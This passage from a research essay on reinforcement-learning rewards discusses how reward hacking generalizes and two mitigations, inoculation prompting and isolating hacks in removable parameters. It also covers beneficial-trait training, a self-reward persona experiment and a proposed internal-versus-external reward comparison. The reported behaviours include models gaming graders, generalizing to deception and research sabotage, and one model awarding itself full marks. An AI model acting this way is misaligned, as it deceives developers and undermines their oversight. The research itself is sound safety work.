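With 12 environments, each trick is strengthened only once, while reasoning about the grader is strengthened all 12 times. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model and finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to become dominant, but that enough variety can still make it dominant. Both calculations leave out a third strategy, doing what the developers intend, which also earns reward in every environment if the graders are accurate. In that case, variety alone favours neither this strategy nor reward-seeking. The outcome may depend on which was more common at the start and how often the graders reward something the developers didn't want.

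Graders that reward cheating can change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks they grade. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on open reward hacking also misbehaved more in situations unlike their training. Højmark and colleagues suggest this happens because such models learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) mentions deception and research sabotage among the behaviours that could follow. A designer who knew only the reward would be unlikely to predict sabotage, since nobody rewarded it.

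Researchers have tried two ways to limit this spread. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that hacking no longer means defying them. This helps, but Højmark and colleagues note that models can still generalize badly. Hu and colleagues confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some hacks the monitors had missed.

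Good behaviour can generalize too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training a model on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness also improved its results on several broader alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in subject areas they had left out of training. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. An external reward can therefore generalize as its designers hope, but success with one model does not reliably predict success with another.

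The closest counterpart with an internal reward is an experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026). Zhong had a small model rate each of its answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and used the rating as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models with different personalities. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another wrote that its answer deserved full marks. Knowing the reward rule was therefore not enough to predict the result. But Zhong calls this a toy project and describes no runs with an external reward, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the self-ratings.

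### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these experiments compares internal and external rewards on equal terms. The hungry-thirsty search covered only internal states, and Højmark and colleagues studied only models trained on external rewards. Experiments with confidence rewards included models trained on correct answers, but an answer key contains information that a model's confidence lacks.

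A reward read from a gauge inside a robot and one read from a camera outside it will produce the same policy if they give the same number at every step and everything else about the training is identical. The policies can differ only if the rewards disagree at some point during training, or if the agents keep learning afterwards.

Researchers could adapt the hungry-thirsty world for this purpose:

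1. Search for the best reward twice, with the same number of candidates. One search uses only hunger and thirst, and the other uses only events that an outside camera could record, such as the agent reaching the water.
2. Train many agents on each of the two winning rewards, with the same algorithm, observations and number of steps. Mark most water sources in blue, so that the agents can learn a misleading cue.
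3. Switch off learning in half of each group.
4. Test all the agents with water sources in new colours, and then with thirst returning twice as fast. Finally, make drinking count as fitness instead of eating, search again for the best reward of each kind, and measure how long the agents that are still learning take to adjust.
5. Before each test, ask people who know the reward and the training layouts to predict what the agents will do. Score these predictions separately from the agents' fitness.

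The agents should be unable to alter either signal, so that tampering doesn't affect the results. If the two groups differed only while they were still learning, the advantage of an internal reward would be that it remains available in new places, and a designer could get the same benefit from an outside camera that worked everywhere.

To compare the two rewards fairly in language models, researchers would have to make the answer key as unreliable as the model's confidence. They could give the key the wrong answers that the model confidently prefers at the start of training. Random errors would not be a fair match because they partly cancel out over many problems, whereas a model's confident mistakes all push it in the same direction. The main remaining difference would be that the key stays fixed while the confidence reward changes with the model.
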